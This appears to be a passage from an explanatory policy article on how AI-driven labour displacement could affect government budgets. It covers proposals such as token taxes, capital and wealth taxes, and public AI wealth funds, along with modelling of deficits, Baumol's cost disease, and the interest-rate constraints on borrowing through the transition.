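The main objection to RAND's study is that it isolates displacement and gives little weight to the extra output AI would bring. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) makes this point using the extreme scenario from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by the AI company Anthropic. In that scenario, the labour share falls from 60% to about 45% by 2030, but GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Since 45% of 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI.

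At the made-up economy's tax rates, the government would collect about 20% more revenue than without AI, enough to pay half the average wage to about a sixth of the workforce. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed in this scenario, and total wages would hold up only because other workers earned more. Revenue would still fall as a share of GDP, from 24% to about 22%, so the government would struggle only if its other spending kept pace with the economy.

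Price and Suresh treat the displacement of all labour as hypothetical, and their framework partly answers Tabarrok. They point out that federal revenue can fall even if real output holds steady, when cheap AI lowers prices. But this applies only if output does not grow and the central bank lets total spending shrink. The argument is weak if output is 32% higher and inflation is normal.

The disagreement is therefore about whether AI could displace many people without raising output much. In the made-up economy, if AI sold at a monopoly price displaces 10% of workers and none find new jobs, GDP would have to be 6% higher to bring revenue back to where it was. AI would have to do twice as much work as the displaced people did. That seems likely if AI is far cheaper than they were, since firms would buy more of its work. It is less likely if AI is only slightly cheaper, though firms would still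 have reason to replace workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies and give self-service checkouts as an example. Weak demand could also limit output, because people who have lost their wages cannot buy much of what AI produces.

Models that include growth often leave out unemployment. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, says its European model probably understates the pressure on budgets because it leaves out unemployment.

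## The case for taxing or owning a share of AI's gains

Optimists and pessimists mostly ask how much revenue today's taxes would bring in. A third group thinks legislators can choose how much to collect. In their view, if AI makes a country richer, the money to compensate displaced workers will exist, and the government has to pass laws that collect it. Some want a tax on AI, some want higher taxes on capital income, wealth or consumption in general, and some want the public to own part of the companies that profit from AI.

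Advocates of these policies often start from how little tax the AI industry pays now. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Five companies that make large profits from AI infrastructure and products (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali cites effective tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon and 7.9% for Alphabet, against a legal rate of 21%. Some of this tax is only postponed, because companies that deduct equipment costs immediately have less to deduct later.

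### The token-tax bill

A token is a small piece of text or data, often a word or part of one, that an AI model processes or produces. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers, so tokens are an obvious thing to tax.

The main token-tax proposal before the U.S. Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Large AI companies would initially pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million, or more if its tokens were worth over $15 billion. That could happen if the company gave much of its AI away or used it mainly in its own business.

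These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise automatically above that. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the unemployment measure used is U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work. The tax would bring in more as job losses reduced revenue from wage taxes, as long as companies kept buying AI. But U-4 rises in any recession, so AI companies would also pay more after a banking crisis. U-4 also leaves out displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs.

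All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, whose name is modelled on that of the agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would pay states, cities, tribes, unions, colleges and nonprofits to hire people for work such as building homes and caring for children and older people. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to what federal employees get, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could pay for training.

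The House referred the bill to two committees, and PolicyRisk lists no vote on it. All its sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans control the House. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill is partly meant to make automation less attractive. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the sponsors argue that the tax would help cancel the tax advantage companies get when they automate a job. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots for the same reason. At its starting rates, the bill would cancel little of that advantage. The government would collect about $3 of every $100 an employer spent on AI, compared with the roughly $35 it collects of every $100 spent on a worker in the 22% tax bracket. According to Osmonbekov,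 DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg told readers that the search company would willingly pay 10%.

Tokens are also hard to measure. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, point out that each company defines its own, so the same prompt can produce different counts in ChatGPT and Claude, and a company can change how it counts. Casar's bill avoids most of this problem by taxing the tokens' value, but tax officials would then have to estimate a value for tokens that nobody sells. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty. The sponsors would tax a company that runs such a model if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs, so officials would have to determine why those costs fell.

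### The range of taxes on AI

Ramzanali's 34 options, which the paper lists without recommending any one of them, show how many places a government could collect the tax.

| Group | Options | Who pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Electricity tax, water fee, gross receipts tax |
| Chips | 2 | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff or export fee |
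| Data | 3 | AI model makers, platforms, data brokers | Data tax, surveillance data tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Token tax, windfall profits tax, public ownership |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General taxes | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs | Value-added tax, wealth tax |

A tax on data centres' electricity is among the easiest to run, because utilities already meter it. Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, has proposed charging data centres above one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour, and projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year (Leddy 2026, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). That implies consumption of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for American data centres in 2023. They use more now, so the projection is probably low.

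Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposes a gross receipts tax on data centre operators. It would apply to a company's sales before costs, so an operator would owe it even in a year of losses. Wyden would also stop data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment at once, and would prioritise people harmed by AI when spending the revenue. Critics at the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute, two think tanks that generally favour low taxes, warn that such measures could push data centres abroad.

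A government can collect money from chips when they cross a border. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The US Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports, so a general export fee would face a legal challenge. A data tax would charge companies for the personal information they collect, for example based on how many people they hold data on. Its supporters argue that people supplied this data and received nothing for it.

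A windfall profits tax applies only to profit above a set level, so it is meant to fall on economic rent. It would raise nothing from an AI company that made no profit, even if its sales were growing fast.

A layoff tax charges employers directly for replacing people, but Wamhoff and colleagues explain that replacement can be hard to identify. A call centre that replaces its staff with chatbots is fairly easy to spot. But a law firm that hires fewer junior lawyers has dismissed nobody, and a new company that starts out with machines has no staff to dismiss. The tax would favour the new company over an older competitor that still employed people.

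### Taxing capital and consumption in general

Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center think that none of these taxes would do what its supporters hope. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (2026), they observe that a tax on AI has two conflicting aims, to discourage companies from using AI and to raise money. The more it discourages them, the less AI there is to tax, so a tax that raises a lot of money has probably not discouraged them much. Discouraging AI use also means the country loses some of the growth.

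They find the same conflict in specific tax designs. A compute tax, charged on the computing power used to train models, discourages the training that improves them and raises less revenue as training becomes more efficient. A token tax falls on useful and wasteful uses alike, and because businesses use AI to make other things, its cost spreads through the economy. A tax on true windfalls would not discourage investment, but the current tax system has trouble identifying them, and the revenue could be years away.

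Gordon and Patel's main argument is that federal debt keeps rising even in Dynan and colleagues' best scenario, but would fall below today's level if the government taxed AI's gains at ordinary rates. They therefore want Congress to tax all capital income more heavily, and warn that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that the problem was solved. But for the debt to fall that far, the government would have to collect about 26% of the new capital income instead of the 15% that Dynan and colleagues expect, and investors would have to keep investing as much as before.

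The largest gap in American taxes on capital is that an investor owes nothing on an asset's rise in value until selling it. If the owner dies first, the heirs can treat the value at the date of death as their purchase price, a rule called step-up in basis. Suppose a founder's shares cost $1 million and are worth $100 million. Selling them would incur about $23.6 million in capital gains tax at the top rate. If the founder dies holding them and the heirs sell the next day, nobody pays capital gains tax on the $99 million increase, though the estate tax may apply. AI has created a great deal of wealth in unsold assets like these.

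Gordon and Patel's options include ending step-up in basis and raising corporate and capital gains tax rates. Wamhoff and colleagues describe Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax, which would tax very rich people each year on gains on shares they have not sold. They suggest a stronger corporate tax as a backup, since it taxes profits before they reach shareholders who may never pay tax on them.

Advocates of taxing capital disagree about full expensing, the rule that lets companies deduct equipment costs at once. Wamhoff and colleagues list repeal among the options. They say a further step, making companies deduct a machine's cost gradually as it wears out, would put machines and workers on a roughly equal footing. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, whom Leddy quotes, would keep full expensing and tax the resulting profits. Repeal would also tax ordinary returns on AI investment,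 so the choice depends partly on how much of the profit is economic rent, the part above an ordinary return.

A wealth tax takes a percentage of what a person owns each year, whether or not those assets have earned anything. A 2% tax takes 40% of the return on an asset that earns 5%, but only 10% of the return on one that earns 20%. It therefore takes a larger share of the income from safe savings than from exceptional gains, though it does tax founders who never sell their shares.

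Many economists prefer a broad tax on consumption, as Gordon and Patel acknowledge. Owners of AI shares would pay it when they spent the proceeds, and it would not discourage saving in the meantime. The Tax Foundation recommends shifting towards consumption taxes whatever AI does to jobs. But displaced workers would pay the tax too. If a 10% value-added tax raised prices by 10%, a $30,000 compensation payment would buy only what $27,300 buys now, and the government would have to pay $33,000 to make up the difference.

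### Tax paid in shares

Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, propose that AI companies pay a tax in shares. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), they argue that the public is entitled to co-own AI because companies trained their models on people's writing, pictures and conversations, mostly without asking. Displaced workers would also receive part of the profits from the technology that replaced them. Polcz and Bearer-Friend's *Time* article, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), calls a tax the best way to secure "the public's standing as a co-owner of AI".

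The company would pay by issuing new shares. To give the public half of a company with 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to a public fund. The company would lose no cash and be worth the same as before, but each old share would represent half as much of it. A company with no profits could still issue shares, whereas a profits tax would collect nothing from it. The public would also get votes, which a cash tax does not provide.

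Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the owners to sue and argue that the government is taking property and must pay for it. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but no court has decided whether a tax can be collected in company shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also concede that the tax would slow AI development somewhat, since investors would put less money into companies that had to give up some of their shares.

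Senator Bernie Sanders used Bearer-Friend and Polcz's idea in the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. The bill would require every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to make a one-time transfer of 50% of its shares to a fund under a seven-member commission. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. Bearer-Friend and Polcz originally did not want the public to hold a controlling stake, but they support Sanders's bill in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (2026). The bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

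*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so a 50% stake would supply only about $425 billion. Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other companies, presumably including large chipmakers and data-centre operators.

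Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable and have no dividends to pass on, so the fund would have to borrow or sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, about half would be left after 14 years, although they might be worth more by then. The full $350 billion a year could instead pay $30,000 each to more than 11 million displaced workers, for whom $1,000 would replace very little of a lost salary.

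AI companies have made milder proposals. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of assets whose returns belong to the public. *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* (Gardels, 2026) reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal does not specify who would finance the fund, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

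Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had earlier suggested that large companies pay an annual tax, in shares, worth 2.5% of their market value. A fund that kept every share would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27 years, whereas Sanders would take half within months.

President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI discussed donating shares and Anthropic stayed out. Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard voluntary stakes as a way for companies to buy off regulation. They expect such stakes to carry no votes, and a later administration could cancel them. A company that volunteers shares also decides how many to give.

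Some proposals would put shares in individual accounts instead. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of the shares that Americans hold, according to Gardels, so even a small account would give most families their first real stake in companies' profits. The 2025 tax law already gives $1,000 in an investment account to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, that becomes about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is too small and comes too late to help a parent who loses a job to AI. Individual accounts also spread votes among many small shareholders, most of whom are passive, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz note, so the public would have less say in how the companies behave.

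### Norway and Alaska

Supporters of public wealth funds usually cite Norway and Alaska, which both invested oil revenue in shares. Norway's parliament created its fund in 1990, but the government made no deposit until 1996 because its budget had no surplus before then. Deposits then came quickly because oil companies in Norway pay a 78% tax on their profits and the state also owns a large part of the oil fields. Ten years after the first deposit, the fund was worth about four-fifths of Norway's GDP. It held about 21 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion) at the end of 2025, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and most of that is investment returns.

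Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its sovereign wealth fund each year, which is the fund's expected return after inflation. It uses the money to cover around a quarter of its budget rather than sending cheques to citizens. At 3%, the fund provides roughly $11,000 per person a year.

Alaskans voted to create the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and the state sent every resident a first dividend of $1,000 in 1982. The fund now holds over $89 billion and paid $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Prices have more than tripled since 1982, so the 2025 dividend buys less than a third of what the first one did. The fund holds about $120,000 for each resident, so it could afford to pay more. But Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax, and legislators spend most of what they draw from the fund on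 public services.

An American fund as large per person as Alaska's would need about $41 trillion, more than a year's GDP and about six times Sanders's estimate. Norway had no surplus to save in its fund's first six years, and indebted governments have none either. They would have to borrow to buy shares, and would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. A tax that companies pay in shares avoids both the wait for a surplus and the borrowing.

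### The technology or the income

Suppose a company replaces a lawyer with AI that costs $10,000 a year. The lawyer cost the company $265,000 a year, and the government collected about $82,000 in tax on the lawyer's pay. At 3%, Casar's tax would bring in $300. The company saves $255,000, and if that becomes profit, the 21% corporate tax collects about $53,600. A tax on AI's price collects less as AI gets cheaper, while an income tax can still reach the savings if they become someone's income. If competition turns the savings into lower prices for customers, neither tax collects much.

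Supporters of taxing the technology can reply that the company may not report that profit for years if it has other deductions, whereas an AI supplier owes a token tax as soon as it makes a sale. They also want to discourage employers from replacing workers with AI, and a tax on all capital income does little to achieve that. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports Casar's bill, adds that if AI replaces few jobs, the tax will simply raise little. Gordon and Patel see that as a weakness, because the debt will need paying whether or not AI replaces anyone. Korinek and Lockwood take a middle course and would tax the AI services that consumers buy, but not the AI that firms use to produce other things.

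The same disagreement divides the supporters of public ownership. Sanders's fund would own AI companies and gain only from the $10,000 that the lawyer's employer pays its AI supplier. OpenAI's fund would also own shares in businesses that use AI, and could receive part of the $255,000.

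## Why estimates of future revenue disagree

How much a government would need to raise from new taxes depends on how much its existing taxes still bring in as income moves from workers to owners of capital. Nearly every economist in this debate accepts that labour bears more tax than capital, but they reach opposite conclusions about future revenue, partly because they compare it with different baselines.

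In 2023, governments in the European Union took 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income in taxes and social contributions, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, by the economists Spencer Bastani, Georg Graetz, Bernat Pla and Oskar Nordström Skans. Workers received 51.9% of value added, which is GDP before taxes on products such as VAT. Out of every €100 of value added, governments collected €19.20 from labour and €9.43 from capital, or €28.63 in all. If the labour share fell by five points, to 46.9%, they would collect €27.76 at the same tax rates, about 3% less, and output would have to grow by about 3.1% to make up the loss. If the labour share fell to zero, they would collect €19.60, and output would have to grow by about 46%.

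These calculations leave out consumption taxes and any new spending, such as compensation. The 3.1% growth needed to restore the old revenue in euros is modest, since the European economy usually grows that much within about three years. But revenue as a share of income drops from 28.6% to 27.8% and stays there however fast the economy grows, so a government whose costs rise in line with the economy would still be short of money.

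### Adding the spending side

Earlier models of automation and public finance dealt mainly with revenue. In *Government size and automation*, Casas and Torres (2024) describe an economy in which a new kind of capital, robots combined with AI, replaces both workers and older machinery. Output rises as the new capital spreads, but tax revenue falls as a share of output because people work less and pay less tax on their labour. In the 2022 working paper, Casas and Torres calculate that if only the tax on capital income were raised to keep that share constant, it would have to reach about 77% at an automation rate of 45%, the highest they consider. The government in their model returns all its revenue to households, so the model leaves out any change in the cost of public services such as schools and hospitals.

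Evidence from earlier automation is mixed. In *Automation and taxation*, Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2024) found that the spread of industrial robots in Europe was associated with lower tax revenue and lower output before 2008, but that these negative effects later faded. Robots affected a small part of the economy, so these results are a weak guide to the effects of AI, which can do office work.

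Bastani and colleagues add the spending. They start from an identity for the primary deficit, with every term as a share of value added:

deficit = public services − tax on labour − tax on capital − tax on consumption − everything else

"Everything else" covers other taxes, minus cash benefits and other spending. In the main calculations it stays constant as a share of value added, so automation can change the deficit only through the labour share and the share that goes to public services. At EU tax rates, the identity becomes:

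change in deficit = 0.174 × fall in labour share + 1.196 × rise in public services' share

The 0.174 is the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. The 1.196 is there because moving a euro from private consumption to public services costs the government that euro plus the 19.6% consumption tax on it.

Bastani and colleagues estimate how far the two shares would move by treating production as a large number of tasks. Machines can do some of them, only people can do the rest, and AI increases the share machines can do. In the model, firms spend the same amount on every task, so the labour share in each sector equals the share of tasks that people do there. Applied to the 2023 national accounts, this implies that machines already do about 54% of the tasks in the market sector and 22% in public services, which include public administration, defence, education, health and social care.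 They assume that a machine that takes over a task initially costs 20% less than a worker.

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. The market-sector increase is about as large as the fall in the corporate labour share worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

Firms that automate have lower costs, and because they compete for a fixed number of workers, wages rise by 2.8%. Everyone who loses a task finds another one. Investors supply as much new capital as firms want at an unchanged cost, and capital income rises by 23%. Output grows by 12%, but revenue from taxes on labour and capital rises by only about 9.5%, because most of the new income goes to capital.

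The effect on the budget then depends on whether the government expands public services. If people want more health care and schooling as they grow richer and the government provides it, the quantity of public services rises by about 11% and the deficit grows by 0.87 points of value added. If the government provides the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before, the deficit falls by 1.54 points.

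The model gives similar answers for larger and smaller shocks:

| Extra tasks automated, market sector (points) | Extra tasks automated, public services (points) | Output growth if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2% | +0.17 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | 11.0% | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.3% | +0.87 | −1.54 |
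| 5 | 5 | 13.5% | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| 10 | 5 | 28.0% | +1.77 | −3.11 |

As a middle course, public services could grow by 7.3% in the benchmark scenario without raising the deficit. Citizens would get more health care and education than before, though less than they would want at their new incomes.

A rise of 0.87 points of value added is about 0.8% of GDP, or two-thirds of what the European Commission expects population ageing to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070. The model leaves out existing debt, which growth makes easier to carry. For a government that owes 100% of GDP, 12% more output lowers the debt ratio to about 89%. But if its primary balance is 0.8 points worse every year and the interest rate equals the growth rate, the ratio returns to 100% after about 14 years. A ten-year forecast can therefore show a lower debt ratio under a policy that eventually raises it.

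### Why health care and teaching cost more

When a firm automates its invoicing, it can afford to pay its remaining staff more. A school has to match that pay to keep its teachers, but each still teaches about 25 children, so the cost per child goes up. The economist William Baumol described this problem in 1967, and it is now known as Baumol's cost disease.

When health care and education become more expensive, people don't cut back enough to stop their share of spending from rising. Bastani and colleagues rely on estimates for 17 European countries, which imply that a 1% rise in the price of public services relative to private goods reduces relative demand for them by only about 0.67%.

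The cost effect is small in their model. Higher wages raise the cost of public services by about 2.1%, automation within those services lowers it by about 0.6%, and the net rise of 1.5% adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit. The remaining 0.79 points come from the shift of income to capital, which is taxed less. The cost effect would be larger if demand for services rose faster than income, as demand for health care has in the United States.

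Automating hospitals and schools faster does not solve the problem, as the rows with a 5-point shock in the market sector show. It makes services cheaper, but all the extra income it creates goes to capital, and citizens ask for more services as they become richer. If services follow demand, the deficit ends up slightly larger. AI that helps doctors and teachers do more without taking over their tasks reduces the deficit, because it makes services cheaper and leaves the labour share unchanged.

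### Differences within Europe

If services follow demand, the benchmark shock raises the deficit in all 27 member states, by between 0.41 points of value added in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia. The increase varies mainly because countries differ in the gap between their tax rates on labour and capital, which is about 7 points in Luxembourg and 29 in Slovakia. If services stay fixed, the deficit falls in every country.

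Greece and Italy, which have the highest debt ratios in the EU, are among the countries with the largest increases. However, the result for Greece depends heavily on how the income of its many self-employed people is classified. Bastani and colleagues count all of that income as capital income. When they count two-thirds of it as labour income, Greece drops from second place to twenty-third.

Pensions and other cash benefits could matter more than public services. They cost EU governments 17.6% of value added in 2023. The benchmark figures are based on the assumption that these benefits grow as fast as the economy, but many governments raise them in line with prices or wages. Their share of value added falls by about 2.0 points if they follow prices, and by about 1.5 points if they follow wages, because wages rise by only 2.8% while the economy grows by 12%. Either fall is larger than the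 0.87-point rise in the deficit, so the budget would improve even if public services follow demand.

German pensions broadly follow wages, so the government would save little in a boom that raised everybody's wages but a good deal in one that mostly benefited owners of capital. The saving would also depend on how many people drew benefits and how the government set new pensions.

### Four assumptions behind the optimistic and pessimistic studies

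The European model contains both an optimistic and a pessimistic result, and the same choices separate the American studies.

| Study | Extra growth from AI | Price of AI | Displaced workers | Public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | None | Not considered | Most find new jobs | Not considered |
| Dynan and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 point of productivity a year | Half of new capital income is a normal return, where capital takes all the gains | Up to 6% stop working, with no loss of output | Grows more slowly than GDP |
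| Price and Suresh | Little | Monopoly price or cost | Find new jobs in some scenarios, none in others | Not part of the revenue estimates |
| Bastani and colleagues | 12% in the benchmark | Cost | All find other tasks | Public services follow demand or stay fixed |

**Whether spending rises with GDP** affects the optimistic results most. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of shared growth, federal debt falls mostly because spending grows more slowly than the economy, much as in the European case with fixed services. They warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, which fits the other European case, where voters want public services to grow with their incomes. They also note that higher wages elsewhere raise the cost of many existing government services, which is Baumol's point.

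The comparison is inexact because the US federal government employs few teachers and doctors, and much of the American lag comes from pension and health insurance rules.

The studies use different measures to judge extra growth. ITIF uses revenue in dollars, which rises in almost any growing economy. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimate that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their share of income. This loss of about half the potential gain is close, in proportion, to the one Dynan and colleagues find for federal debt.

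In the Yale scenario GDP grows by 3.3% a year, according to Axios, against the 1.8% that CBO projects. After four years the economy would be about 6% larger than in the baseline, so revenue would be higher in dollars but lower as a share of GDP. By ITIF's test the tax base has held up, while by the test that Bastani and colleagues use, the budget is in worse shape unless spending grows more slowly than GDP. The dollar figure is the right measure for a government that only wants to keep paying its present bills, and the share of GDP is the right one if those bills grow with the economy. Either way, $216 billion is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO expects for 2030.

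The price of AI alone matters less than the pessimistic studies suggest. In the European model, suppliers sell AI at cost, yet taxable income rises because employers hire the workers AI displaces and pay them more. Cheap AI threatens the budget when those workers stay out of work and prices fall, the combination that Price and Suresh warn about.

High prices for AI create economic rents, which can help the budget. Bastani and colleagues show that if AI raises the share of income that goes to these profits, the deficit shrinks as long as the government taxes them more heavily than ordinary capital income. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the United States does. The government must also be able to tax the profits. In the same European model, the deficit rises if foreigners own the new capital, even when services are held fixed.

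Assumptions about re-employment are the main reason the pessimists' estimates differ from everyone else's. In the European estimate, the economy grows by 12% partly because no worker stays idle. Dynan and colleagues also find no loss of output, because they assume that something makes up for the people who drop out of work. Price and Suresh take seriously the possibility that nothing makes up for them.

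A rough calculation shows how much the deficit depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs. In the favourable European case, services stay fixed and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. If 1% of the workforce never finds new work, however, output is about 1% lower and the government loses taxes worth about 0.45% of value added. Paying those people half the average wage costs another 0.23%. If the rest of government spending is unchanged, each 1% of the workforce without work adds nearly 0.7 points to the deficit, and a little over 2% would cancel the whole improvement.

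How quickly firms can add capital matters for the same reason. The European model gives firms all the capital they want, but capital takes time to build. When Bastani and colleagues hold the capital stock fixed to represent the short run, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall by 9% to 10%. The deficit still rises by 0.47 points if services follow demand. If services stay fixed, it still falls, but by only 0.34 points instead of 1.54. Most of the improvement that could pay for compensation would therefore arrive after the new data centres and machines were in place, but many workers would need the money earlier.

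## Whether indebted governments could borrow through the transition

A government could borrow to compensate workers in the years between the job losses and the gains from AI, then let growth shrink the debt relative to GDP. Whether this works depends on the interest rate lenders charge, which AI could raise or lower.

### A five-year loan

Suppose a state owes 120% of GDP and has a primary balance of zero, so its revenue covers all its spending except interest. For five years it borrows an extra 3% of GDP a year to pay displaced workers. In the United States that would be about $960 billion a year, enough to give $30,000 each to 32 million people, nearly a fifth of the labour force. Nominal GDP grows by 4% a year, so the state pays 3% interest on its debt if the interest-growth gap is −1 percentage point, and 6% if the gap is +2.

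| Interest-growth gap | Debt ratio after five years | Debt ratio without the programme | Extra GDP needed to return to 120% | Debt ratio ten years after the programme ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 129% | 114% | 7.5% | 117% |
| 0 | 135% | 120% | 12.5% | 135% |
| +2 | 148% | 132% | 23% | 179% |

The programme adds about 15 points of GDP to the debt in every row. The rest of the difference comes from interest on existing debt. At a gap of +2, that debt grows by 12 points in five years even if displaced workers get nothing, so whether such a state can afford the loan depends mostly on the cost of its existing debt.

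The fourth column shows how much larger than expected the economy would have to be to undo the increase. The 12% gain in the European benchmark would be enough at a gap of −1 and almost enough at zero. At +2 it would be about half of what is needed.

Most governments would start from a worse position. The United States already has a federal primary deficit of about 2.6% of GDP, and adding the programme to that would take the debt ratio to 148% even at a gap of zero. Extra debt also tends to raise interest rates. CBO's rule of thumb is about 0.02 percentage points for each point on the debt ratio, so 15 points would add 0.3 percentage points to the rate. That would eventually cost 0.4% of GDP a year on a debt of 135% of GDP.

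### The IMF's warning

The IMF thinks that many governments have little room left to borrow through the transition. Ten-year government bond yields in the Group of Seven rose by over a percentage point between February and September 2026, to their highest level in nearly two decades, according to Dabla-Norris and Valdes. Governments pay these yields on new borrowing, so their interest bills are rising too.

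American governments spent about 2.8% of GDP on interest before the pandemic and 4.3% in 2025. Dabla-Norris and Valdes project 5.7% for 2031, about as much as the country will spend on Social Security. In April, the IMF expected interest to approach 5% by that year. The difference between the two projections is about a quarter of what the five-year programme would cost each year.

Higher yields also raise governments' interest costs faster than they used to, because governments are borrowing for shorter periods. The US Treasury has added nearly $5 trillion of bills, which fall due within a year, since the pandemic. In the Group of Seven and Spain, nearly 30% of government debt now matures within a year, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). At that share, a government owing 120% of GDP would have to refinance about 36% of GDP every year, and a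 one-point rise in rates would cost it about 0.36% of GDP within a year.

The IMF simulated a two-percentage-point rise in short-term interest rates for governments with different debts. After one year, the debt ratio had risen by between 1.1 and 5.4 percentage points. It rose most when a government owed 100% of GDP, mostly in short-term bonds, and investors worried that it might be unable to refinance that debt.

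Poorer countries have less room to borrow. Interest takes over 15% of tax revenue in low-income countries, compared with around 9% between 2011 and 2019. Governments with a B credit rating, well below investment grade, sold about a third as much in bonds in 2025 as in 2017, and the average life of those bonds fell from 16 years to 8. A government in that position would struggle to borrow another 3% of GDP a year.

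Some of the rise in yields may be temporary, since the war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices and inflation. Lenders have charged rich countries more but have kept lending to them. The IMF notes that no recent bond sell-off has matched Britain's in 2022. However, AsiaOne reports that interest rates now exceed expected nominal growth in several countries, which moves them from the first row of the table towards the third.

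### How expected growth raises interest rates

Expected growth from AI raises interest rates in two ways. Companies that expect AI to be profitable borrow to build data centres, competing with governments for savings. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the saving argument with a standard formula:

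real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption per person / σ

Impatience is how much people prefer to spend now rather than later, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years when interest rates change. If impatience is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. The interest rate is one percentage point above the growth rate in both cases, so the boom would not help a government that had to refinance all its debt at the new rate.

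Faster growth improves the gap between interest rates and growth for public debt only if σ is above 1, because interest rates then rise by less than growth. If σ is below 1, they rise by more and the gap worsens. Economists disagree about the value. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often assume it is below 1, while researchers on asset prices often assume it is above 1. One estimate from mortgage borrowers is 0.1, which would mean that one extra percentage point of growth raises interest rates by ten points.

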